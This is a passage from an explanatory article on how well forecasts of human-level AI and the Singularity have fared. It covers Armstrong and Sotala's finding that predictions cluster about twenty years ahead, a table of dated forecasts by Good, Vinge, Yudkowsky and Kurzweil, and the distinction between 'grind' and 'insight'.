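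Armstrong and Sotala found more evidence of another habit, predicting human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. About a third of the predictions they classed as expert fell in that range, and the non-expert predictions looked much the same. But the comparison between the two groups was wrong. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) explains that they had probably mistaken a spreadsheet column recording how people reached their predictions for one recording who was an expert. The mistake doesn't affect the lifetime test.

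Armstrong then re-sorted the predictions into four groups of forecasters. The share that fell 10 to 25 years ahead was 54% among researchers working specifically on AGI, 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everyone else. The groups were small, but the clustering remained. Bostrom has called twenty years "the sweet spot for prognosticators of radical change", according to the discussion guide *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*. An event twenty years away is close enough to matter, but the forecaster may have retired before anyone can show that the date was wrong.

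This habit could produce much of the pattern Maes and Kelly noticed, even if forecasters did not fear death. The average 60-year-old American can expect to live another 23.6 years, so a forecaster who always said "in twenty years" would place the event within most adults' lifetimes, though only just within the lifetimes of many older people.

### How individual predictions have fared

Chalmers lists the dates that four prominent writers on the Singularity had given. The forecasts aren't all for the same event.

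| Forecaster | Forecast | Forecaster's age in the predicted year | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. J. Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine by 2000 | 84 | Wrong |
| Vernor Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | 61 to 86 | Still open |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, 1996 | A Singularity by 2021 | 42 | Wrong |
| Ray Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI by 2030 | 82 | Still open |

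Good's date and the end of Vinge's range fit the suspicion about lifetimes fairly well, but Yudkowsky's doesn't, since he could expect to live for decades after 2021. Kurzweil's date for the Singularity itself, 2045, doesn't fit either. He will turn 97 that year, and according to the 2024 life table, a 78-year-old American man has about a 6% chance of living to 97.

Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, gave up his date long before it passed. He had based it on how fast computers were improving. Chalmers notes that the article is now labeled "obsolete" and that Yudkowsky no longer endorses the estimate or the argument behind it.

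Vinge was more careful than the others. He gave a range, writing only that he would "be surprised" if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. In his 2007 talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, he still found a Singularity plausible in the fairly near future but considered what might happen without one. He died in 2024. He was right about the years before 2005, and his range still has a few years to run.

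Kurzweil's forecast may be hard to judge even in 2030, because researchers already disagree about whether AGI exists.

The record so far is two failures and no successes. Until an event happens, a forecast that it will come by a certain year can only be wrong or still open, and the forecasts with the earliest dates fail first. The failures show that these dates were too early, and that being well informed about the subject didn't prevent the mistake. But we can't infer from them whether the event is five years away or a hundred.

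Armstrong and Sotala suggest a reason such forecasts go wrong. They distinguish "grind", progress that comes from steady work and money, from "insight", which needs a new idea. People can often predict grind quite well, but nobody knows how to predict when someone will have an idea. Forecasters who rely on the growth of computing power treat human-level AI as a matter of grind. That is reasonable only if they have shown that no new insights are needed, and many didn't try to show this.

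Forecasters also rarely find out how accurate they are, because the event they are predicting hasn't happened. In a later paper with Sotala and a third colleague, summarized in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong again found that experts' dates for AI are unreliable and that models generally do better than expert judgement. That is a reason to write out the inputs to a forecast, even when some are guesses.

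In 2010, Chalmers thought that software was a bigger obstacle than hardware and wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. He still put its chance of arriving before 2100 at "somewhere over one-half". His forecast would prove too late if human-level AI arrived well before 2040. It is easier to use in the lifetime formula than a single year such as 2021, because it indicates both the chance of arrival and how that chance is spread over time.
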